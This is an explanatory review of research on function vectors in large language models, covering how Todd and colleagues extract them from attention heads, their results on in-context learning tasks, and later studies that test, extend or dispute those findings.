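# How Eric Todd's function vector findings have been received and used

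## The function vector finding and what its authors say it means

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers taken from inside a language model. It represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adding it to the model's internal state makes the model do that task on a prompt that never mentions it. Eric Todd, a PhD student at Northeastern University, found these vectors with five co-authors, including his adviser David Bau, whose lab studies the internal workings of neural networks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how to extract the vectors and reports tests on more than 40 tasks, in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Other researchers have since disputed how much of a model's ability to learn from examples these vectors explain, whether they encode the task itself, and how useful they are for controlling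 models.

### In-context learning and the parts of a transformer

Given the prompt "arrive: depart, small: big, common: rare, fast:", a capable language model continues with "slow". The prompt doesn't name the relation between the words, and the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training) don't change. Doing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, or ICL. In *In-context Learning*, a set of course notes from Bau's lab, Atkinson and Harsha (2024) define it by a measurable sign, which is that prediction error falls as examples are added to the prompt. They trace the modern interest in ICL to the 2020 paper on GPT-3.

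Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the stream. At the last token of the prompt, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

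Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a block that works on one token position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. After the last layer, a decoder turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Todd and colleagues did most of their analysis on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in all.

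Information moves between token positions only through attention, so whatever the last position holds about the example pairs must have come through attention heads. Todd and colleagues therefore searched only the heads. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take one head's contribution, average it over many prompts, and add it somewhere else.

### How the extraction works

Todd's team first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added that average while GPT-J processed a zero-shot prompt, which contains a query but no examples. When they added it at layer 12, the model produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. Something in the average evidently encoded the task, so the team looked for a smaller set of components that encoded it better.

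For the antonym task the search starts from 100 prompts, each with ten correct pairs and a query. The method keeps only prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. For every head, the average output at the last token is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $t$ is the task and $P_t$ the set of prompts. Averaging washes out the particular words and leaves what the prompts have in common. That is chiefly the antonym relation, though in principle it also includes their shared question-and-answer layout.

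The next step tests which heads matter. The team ran the model on shuffled-label prompts, whose example answers are scrambled. Todd and colleagues give a sample on their conference poster in which "bright" pairs with "fragile" and "lost" with "narrow", followed by the query "fast". Such a prompt no longer shows the task, so "slow" gets a lower probability. Then they replaced a single head's output with its average from the good prompts and measured the change. This is the causal indirect effect (CIE):

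$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] \;-\; f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The tilde marks the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives it. As a made-up example, if the replacement raises the probability of "slow" from 0.05 to 0.08, that head's CIE on that prompt is 0.03. The general technique is called activation patching. In a lecture to students, Bau (2026) compared it to transplant surgery between a healthy patient and a sick one, where most transplants do nothing but occasionally one treats the cause.

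One task and one prompt would be a thin basis for choosing heads. The team therefore averaged the CIE over 25 shuffled prompts per task and then over all the tasks in a set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\mathrm{mean}} \;\Big[\; \underset{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \Big]$$

For GPT-J the set held 18 tasks, those on which ten examples got the model above the score from always guessing the commonest answer. The heads with the highest average indirect effect form a set $\mathcal{A}$. In GPT-J it has 10 members, because for most tasks the gains began to level off around there. Larger models got more, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which in both cases comes to about 2% of all heads. In GPT-J they cluster in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attend mostly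 to the answers in the example pairs. (Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, show a similar pattern.)

The function vector is the sum of these heads' averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task and only the averages change, so the antonym vector and the country-to-capital vector come from the same ten heads. The team adds a vector to the stream at the last token of a new prompt, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2). They chose this depth because it worked well in practice.

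Todd and colleagues sum the outputs of attention heads from different layers and insert the total at a single layer. They justify this by pointing out that layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, which gives nearby layers a common vector space. They also cite earlier work in which swapping adjacent transformer layers changed little.

### How well it works

The main results cover six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, putting a verb in the past tense, and forming a plural. The table gives average accuracy before and after adding the vector.

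| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Zero-shot prompts are the harder test because a bare query gives the model no hint of what to do, whereas a shuffled prompt still shows the right kind of answer, and models can guess some tasks even from wrong labels. The comparison with the cruder method also suggests this. Adding the average of the whole stream took GPT-J to 79.5% on shuffled prompts, moderately below the function vector, but to only 9.5% on zero-shot ones.

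Todd and colleagues calculated these percentages using only queries that the model already answered correctly when given ten examples. GPT-J's score of 57.5% is therefore best read as the share of its ten-example ability that one vector recovers, not as its accuracy on all queries. The filter does not seem to inflate the scores much, since without it GPT-J's results dropped only slightly, on a few tasks. The scoring was also lenient for answers of several tokens, because it checked only the first token.

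On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot averages were lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the largest Llama 2. Results also varied widely by task. In one set of zero-shot tests, the country-capital vector reached 83.2% and the past-tense vector 19.7%. For a few tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport, the vector had little effect in GPT-J at any layer. The finding is therefore solid for many simple tasks but inconsistent across the whole collection, with better results in the largest model. The team also got the vectors to work in other prompt formats and in ordinary sentences.

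### A second discovery on the same day

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reported a vector closely related to the function vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. The two teams worked independently, and Todd and colleagues (2024) note on their project website that both preprints appeared on the same day.

Hendel and colleagues started from learning theory. If a model really learns a rule from its examples, they reasoned, one should be able to split its work into two parts. A learning step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$ that does not depend on the query, and an application step $f$ uses $\theta$ on the query $x$ without looking back at the demonstrations:

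$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

(This $\mathcal{A}$ is a procedure, unrelated to Todd's set of heads.) To get a $\theta$ that did not depend on the real query, they ran the model on the demonstrations with a dummy query and took the whole hidden state at the last token from an intermediate layer. They called it a task vector, a term other researchers had coined for differences between model weights. Then they ran the model on the real query alone and replaced the hidden state at the same layer with $\theta$.

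Across 18 tasks and seven models, patching in the vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the vector, the models managed 10–20%. In a second experiment, the prompt gave examples of one task while the vector came from another, and the model mostly did the vector's task. Given examples of turning verbs into the past tense and the vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For the two other pairs of tasks, it did the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

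The 80–90% and 57.5% figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the interventions differed. Hendel and colleagues replaced the entire state at a layer they had picked for its accuracy on separate development data, while Todd's team added a sum from a few heads to the existing state at a depth they fixed in advance. Together, the two papers show that a single vector, which both teams could extract and move by simple means, carries enough information about a demonstrated task for the model to do it. Hendel and colleagues conclude that in-context learning (ICL) works by compressing the examples into one vector, though they add that they studied simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Todd and colleagues claim less, calling function vectors a key mechanism but "not yet a complete accounting of how ICL works". *Understanding Task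 Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the mechanism behind such vectors as poorly understood.

### References to functions

The name "function vector" implies a comparison with function references in programming. In many languages, a program can store a reference to one of its functions, a small piece of data that does not contain the function's code but lets the program call it later on any input. Todd and colleagues trace the idea to the lambda calculus, a formal theory of functions from the 1930s, and report that transformers develop "a rudimentary form of function references". Bau (2023), in a blog post also titled *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, omits the qualifier "rudimentary". He cites Alonzo Church's 1936 insight that functions become far more powerful once they can treat other functions as data, asks whether neural networks learn to do the same, and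 writes that his student has found evidence that they do.

According to the project website, a function vector "does not directly perform a task" but can trigger a procedure that the model executes. A simpler rival explanation draws on a kind of arithmetic long known to work on word vectors, in which adding a fixed offset to the vector for a country gives a result near the vector for its capital. A function vector may be just such an offset, in which case it would not need to trigger a procedure.

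Antonyms make a neat counterexample. Suppose some fixed offset $v$ led from every word to its opposite. Then for "big" ($w$) and "small" ($w'$),

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would have to be zero and "big" and "small" would be the same vector. No constant shift can send two different words to each other, yet a constant function vector does get GPT-J to produce antonyms. The layers above the insertion point must therefore do more than pass the sum along.

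The vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is added, which is a second argument that it does more than boost likely answers. The effect is strongest in the early and middle layers and falls to almost nothing near the top. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. Later layers apparently have to act on the vector for it to work. If it were only an offset on the final word, the residual stream would carry it to the output equally well from any layer, including the last ones. Todd and colleagues' third argument, from decoding the vectors into words, supports the same conclusion.

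Together, these arguments rule out the idea that the vector is just a word offset, and they make "trigger" a fair word for what it does. They support "reference" less firmly, because a reference in a program picks out one procedure and calls it every time, while the past-tense vector succeeded on a fifth of its queries. The team infers from the vector's effects that components in the middle layers execute the task, but did not identify which ones.

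### A bottleneck, two stages and the right level of abstraction

Todd and Bau discussed the work in *Opening AI's Black Box*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast that the directory Metacast lists under 5 April 2024. Todd mainly described the finding as a bottleneck. The team had tested more than 40 tasks, and the same small set of heads seemed to mediate all of them, as though the model had one channel for passing on what the task was. Bau said this was the big surprise for him, because he could have imagined heads that specialised in antonyms, yet Todd kept finding largely the same heads when he repeated the search on other tasks.

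The published method cannot fully show this on its own, because ranking heads by their average effect over 18 tasks favours shared heads from the start. Better evidence comes from tasks left out of the ranking. The team chose the heads using only tasks whose answer is absent from the prompt, but the same heads also gave working vectors for extractive tasks, such as picking the one fruit out of a list of animals. In the strict sense, "bottleneck" would mean that task information can pass only through these heads. The CIE does not test that, because it measures how much restoring a head's output helps a model that is failing the task, not how much a working model loses when the head is removed.

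Todd also thinks of a transformer as running two processes, one that works out from the context what to do and another that uses the result to predict the next token. The first process might run in the early half of the layers and the second in the later half. Most of the heads he found are around the middle, just before the switch. He presented this as an intuition that matched the results. Hendel's split into a learning step and an application step expresses nearly the same idea in symbols. That split has some independent support, because Hendel's procedure worked best at a similar intermediate layer in every model tested, whatever the model's size.

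Bau was the more cautious of the two. He said researchers know what they build these networks from but do not yet know the right level of abstraction for understanding them, which could be single neurons, heads, or something larger. He described function vectors as one proposal. A single vector can summarise a dozen heads that act together, though this blurs the differences between them, and the vector's strong causal effects count somewhat in the summary's favour. He said he did not know whether it would turn out to be one of the right abstractions, but he thought it hinted at more structure to find, perhaps at a higher level still.

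Todd's homepage lists an invited talk on function vectors at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute in May 2024. In August 2024, he wrote on the homepage that interpretability researchers were still trying to understand the right level of abstraction. In a workshop talk, *Traces of Meaning and Binding in LLMs*, Bau (2026) places the representation of functions in a progression from tokens through concepts and factual knowledge to theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe.

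## Whether function vectors explain in-context learning

Researchers had several explanations of in-context learning (ICL) before function vectors appeared. The best known comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. A head in an earlier layer helps by recording, at each position, which token came just before. Olsson's team argued that induction heads play a major role in ICL generally, not just in literal copying, and in large models as well as small ones.

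Another family of theories treats ICL as learning that takes place within a single run of the model. In some versions, the attention layers carry out something like gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks) on the examples in the prompt. In others, ICL is Bayesian inference. Training gives the model a prior over possible tasks $\theta$, the examples $S$ narrow it down, and the prediction for a query $x$ averages over the tasks that remain plausible:

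$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid S)\, d\theta$$

According to the function vector account, a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task to the last token, and later layers apply it. This can be compatible with the Bayesian theory, which describes what a good learner should compute, because a function vector could be where the model stores the result. Induction heads are a more direct rival explanation, because researchers can disable either kind of head and compare the effects on in-context learning.

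Todd and colleagues write that in-context learning (ICL) had seemed complex enough to be inscrutable, but that they had found "a simple mechanism" common to many tasks. In the same paragraph, they caution that function vectors do not yet fully account for ICL and claim to clarify only "one level of mediation within ICL".

### What happens when the heads are missing

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran the reverse of Todd's causal test by disabling attention heads in working models. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, and Llama 2.

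They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model the same 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly the head attended, at each token's second appearance, to the token that had followed its first. The function vector (FV) score was Todd's causal indirect effect, averaged over 26 tasks. They kept 19 other tasks for the test. They classified the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and FV heads, respectively.

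Function vector (FV) heads and induction heads hardly overlap. In seven of the models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads are at around the same percentiles for FV score. Removing heads with high induction scores may therefore also remove heads that help form function vectors.

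Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by running the test twice. First they took the heads that ranked highest on one score, from the top 1% to the top 20% of all heads, and replaced each head's output with its average over the task prompts. Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy (accuracy on prompts with a few examples, here ten) the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. Then they repeated the test "with exclusion", so that when they removed induction heads they kept any that were also top FV heads, and vice versa. Removing FV heads still lowered accuracy sharply, but in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now had about as little effect as removing random heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

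This is good evidence that models need FV heads for few-shot tasks, which the original paper had not tested. However, the comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, which is also what the test measured. They chose induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces the advantage but does not remove it.

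The FV heads can also be necessary for in-context learning without their summed vector being sufficient. Removing the heads lowered few-shot accuracy in Pythia 2.8B and the other models. Adding their summed vector to shuffled-label prompts restored performance in most of the other models, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

### Why an older measure pointed to induction heads

Olsson's team had measured ICL through the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. They compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, and with their sign convention it is

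$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A larger $\Delta$ means the model gains more from the extra context. On this measure the result was the opposite. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than FV heads, though less clearly as size increased. The two research groups had used the term "in-context learning" for different abilities. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so induction heads, which copy from earlier text, have much more to copy by the 500th token.

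A training experiment in Bau's lab supports this reading. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model while removing much of the incentive to copy. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that the model could predict by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. The token-loss difference jumped early in training in an ordinary model but got worse in the Hapax model. When the team recomputed the difference using only positions that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

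*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* shows a similar split by position in the text. This 2026 study compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. With 9% of heads disabled, the harm from losing FV heads soon levels off, while the harm from losing induction heads keeps growing over a context of 4,096 tokens. In the latter two models, losing induction heads eventually does more harm than losing FV heads. For few-shot tasks, FV heads matter more in all three models.

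### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became FV heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, but FV heads never became induction heads. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, so function vectors probably can't explain the earliest gains.

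The pair offer two conjectures. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, the model first learns to copy, and some of the copying heads later switch to a mechanism that works better. This does not explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The other is that the heads do both jobs at once, and their induction scores fall only because their attention spreads over more kinds of pattern. But if the heads mattered because they combined both jobs, removing FV heads with little induction behaviour should have done little harm, and it did serious damage.

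Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first conjecture by suppressing induction heads during training, which the Hapax experiment comes close to doing. The Hapax model developed fewer and weaker induction heads than the ordinary model and was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens. FV heads still developed, and they mattered for tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. On 34 such tasks, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%.

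Even the ordinary model's small lead came partly from copying, because some tasks have few possible answers and the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin's team kept the right answer out of the examples, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, the ordinary model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

FV heads therefore do not seem to need a full induction stage first. A weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, since Hapax reduced induction without eliminating it. The main comparison also used one training run per condition, and both models still performed poorly on the tasks.

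### Mechanisms that a function vector leaves out

Todd's later work is some of the best evidence that function vectors only partly explain in-context learning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words instead of single tokens. A model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The team looked for heads that made "ax" more likely before the model had produced "w", reasoning that such a head must be carrying the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, disabling these heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms. Disabling token-level induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense but did not damage those tasks.

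Scores for concept heads and FV heads correlate weakly in all four models tested, and the same head ranks first on both scores in each of the two Llama models. However, the two kinds of head have different effects on translation. When Feucht's team took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the FV heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

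In the programming analogy, the FV heads supply the function and the concept heads supply its argument. A model needs both to translate from examples, so function vectors are only part of the explanation, even on tasks where they work.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, studied a form of ICL further from the original experiments. They trained small four-layer transformers on sequences of facts such as "kb = i", where the letters stand for elements of a finite group. (A group is a set with an operation resembling multiplication and an identity element that acts like the number 1.) The letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the model has to work out each answer from the earlier facts in the same sequence.

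The team found symbolic mechanisms:

- **Copying.** A single head finds the same fact earlier in the sequence, or the same fact with its two letters swapped, and copies the answer.
- **Identity recognition.** One head promotes both letters in the question, and another suppresses whichever letter the context has shown to be the identity. The other letter is the answer.
- **Cancellation.** The model keeps the letters that belong to the same group and eliminates answers already taken. If "xb = g" is known, "xy" can't also be g.

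A function vector is an average over many prompts, and averaging would erase what each letter means in this particular sequence, which is the information that matters here. These toy models were trained for one purpose, so large language models may not work the same way. But the toy models show that a transformer can learn from context in ways that a reusable task vector would not capture.

The models' behaviour is not fully explained either. On questions that copying can't answer, the main model scored 87.3% on average across sequence lengths. The identity and cancellation rules could solve 67.8% of those questions, and associativity, the rule for chaining facts together, could solve another 16.9%. But the model scored only about 60% on questions designed to test associativity, and the team did not trace a mechanism for it.

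### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Hendel and colleagues warned that more complex tasks might need something more elaborate than a single vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* shows that some very simple tasks also need this. It combines a task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model must switch each letter's case. The table compares ordinary ICL with Hendel's task vectors in Llama 7B.

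| Two-way task | ICL with ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 70% | 47% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

For letter case, the vector scored 91% and 99% on tasks that required conversion in only one direction. On the mixed task, it typically produced the right letter in the wrong case.

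The proposed explanation is that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example $(x_0, y_0)$ gives a predictor of the form $W = y_0 x_0^\top$, up to scaling. This is a rank-one matrix, so everything it outputs is a multiple of $y_0$. A two-way task requires

$$Wx = y \quad\text{and}\quad Wy = x$$

Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $y_0$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Substituting gives $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The predictor can therefore only copy its input or negate it. Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions in the table, which fits if the model represents opposites roughly as negatives of each other.

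The proof covers only simplified transformers with linear attention, but it correctly predicted which tasks would fail in a real model, so it is fairly strong evidence against the idea that ICL always compresses its examples into one vector of this kind. It is weaker evidence about Todd's function vectors, because the experiment replaced whole hidden states, as Hendel did, instead of adding the outputs of selected attention heads, as Todd did.

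### How the heads build the vector

Hendel's team left open how a model forms its task vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, give part of an answer for function vectors. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and computed a separate vector for each prompt. By blocking attention so that the last token could see only one example and the query, they obtained that example's own contribution $v_i$. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

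$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average, and the reconstructed vector kept most of the original's effect on zero-shot prompts.

Wang's team built prompts in which two-thirds of the examples were ambiguous, meaning that they fitted more than one task (turning "Paris" into "Paris" could be capitalising or copying). FV heads paid more attention to the clear examples, and more so when information could first pass between the examples. The researchers then separated the effect of where the heads attend from the effect of the information they take from there. Changes in where the heads attend improved the vector more consistently than changes in that information.

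Summing the heads' outputs can also hide differences between the heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a 2025 study, examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". It finds that several heads each write a distinct piece of the "+1" function, and that the pieces add up to the whole function.

In other cases the heads work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models on number rules with two possible answers and found "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. In one case the two groups' effects were so nearly equal that removing both left the model's average preference for the correct answer almost unchanged. Removing only the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would give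 about 50%, so these models could barely do the task. Wang also selected the heads by a different method from Todd's. One group of cancellers supported correct answers on an antonym task, which suggests that a head's role depends on the task.

### Deriving function vectors from theory

Two physicists at Princeton have tried to show why a transformer would form function vectors at all. In a conference abstract, Raj and Reddy, in *Statistical Mechanics of Function Vectors*, interpret the vector as an internal state that specifies a prior over functions. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, give a fuller theory, in which a simplified transformer builds the vector one layer at a time. Layer $\ell$ computes a summary of the $N$ examples $z_i$,

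$$\varphi_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_\ell(z_i, \Phi_{\ell-1})$$

where $\Phi_{\ell-1}$ collects the summaries from all earlier layers and $\lambda_\ell$ determines what to extract from each example. The process resembles a game of twenty questions, in which each question depends on the answers so far.

Depth helps only if the result of an early measurement changes which measurement is most useful next. Raj and Reddy work this out for linear regression, where the hidden task is a list of coefficients. If the coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution, the uncertainty left after a measurement is the same whatever the result, so one wide layer does as well as several narrow ones. If the possible tasks form a tree, each result shows which branch to explore, and several layers do better. The small transformers they trained matched these predictions, and intervening on the intermediate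 vectors changed what information later layers gathered.

The theory connects function vectors with Bayesian inference, since the vector holds what the model has inferred about the task. But the design guarantees that function vectors explain in-context learning, because information from the examples can reach the query only through the vector. In an ordinary language model, the last token can also attend to the examples directly.

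Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to find the heads with less computation. They calculate a head's average attention from one kind of token to another, use this "mean field" to predict the head's output, and subtract the prediction from the actual output. A large remainder means the head is responding to something specific to the prompt. Choosing heads by the size of this remainder gave vectors about as accurate as those from Todd's causal search, and took a single run of the model.

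Adler and colleagues say they are not proposing a competing theory of in-context learning. But their result shows that the heads stand out on a measure that does not depend on the right answers, which makes the heads look less like a product of Todd's selection method.

### What a mechanistic explanation would require

Locating the heads shows where task information passes. A mechanistic explanation would also have to show how the model's weights turn examples into a vector, and how later layers combine that vector with the query to produce an answer. The work on weighted sums has made progress on the first part. Work on the second is less advanced, and Raj and Reddy describe the circuits behind function vectors as still unclear.

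An explanation of in-context learning would also have to include a measure of how much of the model's behaviour the mechanism covers. *In-Context Algebra* is a useful example because its team wrote the candidate algorithms as ordinary programs, counted how many questions each could solve, and intervened on the transformer to check whether it used them. None of these studies provides a similar count for function vectors in a large language model. Such a count would have to include two-way tasks, as well as tasks given as instructions in the prompt, for which models use partly different heads.

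## Whether a function vector encodes the task itself

A function vector taken from antonym prompts makes a model produce antonyms, but that does not settle what the vector represents. It might represent the antonym relation in general, something narrower, such as answering antonym questions in English after a series of question-and-answer pairs, or just a set of likely answers. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by decoding the vectors, adding them together, and changing the prompt while keeping the task the same.

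### New templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted their vectors from prompts that label each query "Q:" and each answer "A:". They then tested the vectors in GPT-J on 20 other templates, with labels such as "input" and "output" or "x" and "f(x)". Averaged over the six main tasks, adding the vector raised accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled-label prompts. The team calls these results similar to those with the original template, although accuracy there was noticeably higher, at 57.5% on zero-shot prompts and 90.8% on shuffled-label prompts. The new templates change only the labels and punctuation, so each still pairs a short input with a short answer.

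Ordinary sentences are a harder test. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the correct antonym within five tokens 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it. One completion defined "limitless" as "finite". With the vector, GPT-J also gave antonyms 52.7% of the time after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where the sentence calls for a synonym. In these tests the team added the vector at every generated token. With the English-French vector, GPT-J sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence, so the vector seems to encode something about French as well as the one-word task.

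### Decoding the vectors into words

The logit lens passes an internal vector through the model's output layer and lists the highest-scoring words. For most tasks, GPT-J's function vectors decode to possible answers. The country-capital vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector gives "received" and "changed". The antonym vector instead gives words that suggest reversal, such as "negate", and the English-French vector gives nonsense.

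Perhaps, then, the country-capital vector only makes city names more likely and the model picks the right one. To test this, Todd's team built substitute vectors that favour the same words. If $D(v)$ is the word distribution that a vector $v$ decodes to, and $Q_{tk}$ is the function vector's distribution cut down to its top $k$ words, the substitute is

$$\hat v_{tk} = \underset{v}{\arg\min}\; \mathrm{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v))$$

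where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. With the top 100 words, the substitute antonym vector scored 4.8% on zero-shot prompts, against 48.2% for the original. For capitalising, the figures were 5.7% and 70.5%. The country-capital substitute did much better, at 58.1% against 83.2%, so for that task favouring city names may do a good deal of the work. Matching all 50,000 or so tokens brought the antonym score up to 39.6%. That says little for the word-list explanation, though, because a full distribution pins down nearly everything in a vector of a few thousand numbers.

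The vector's effect also depends on the query. For South Africa, the country-capital vector raised the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3, although "London" is among the words the vector decodes to. This result and the loss of effect in late layers, described earlier, are good evidence that the vector triggers a later computation. They do not show that the same vector would work wherever the task comes up.

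### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector encodes a task, parts of the vector might correspond to parts of the task. Todd's team tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns "Italy", Last-Copy returns "France", and First-Capital returns "Rome". Suppose each vector is the sum of a part $s$ that selects an item and a part $r$ that says what to do with it. Then Last-Copy plus First-Capital minus First-Copy is

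$$(s_{\text{last}} + r_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + r_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + r_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + r_{\text{capital}}$$

which should be a vector for Last-Capital and make the model answer "Paris". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on all queries, including those it gets wrong with ten examples.

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted directly | Vector made by addition |
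|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the sum beat both the extracted vector and the examples, but for French it failed. The results also varied by model. The composed capital vector scored 37% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 86% for ten examples, but 94% in the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 81%. The composed translation vector still scored only 17% in the largest model. The directly extracted vector scored 13% there, so the addition was not the main problem.

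Todd and colleagues suggest that composing function vectors works when selecting a word and transforming it are separate mechanisms. The successes fit this explanation, but every test involved selecting a word and then transforming it. None combined two transformations, such as finding an antonym and then translating it. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) draws a parallel between the composition result and its own finding that simple analogies between sets of model weights can produce new functions.

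### Instructions instead of examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" describes the same task as a list of country-capital pairs. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd's method to such instructions, which a large Llama model wrote. They replaced the shuffled-label prompts with text unrelated to the task, such as ordinary prose or instructions for a different task. They then ranked the heads and summed their average outputs as before.

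The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads than the demonstration vectors did. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, instructions and demonstrations shared 7 in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B ones. This overlap is small but larger than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

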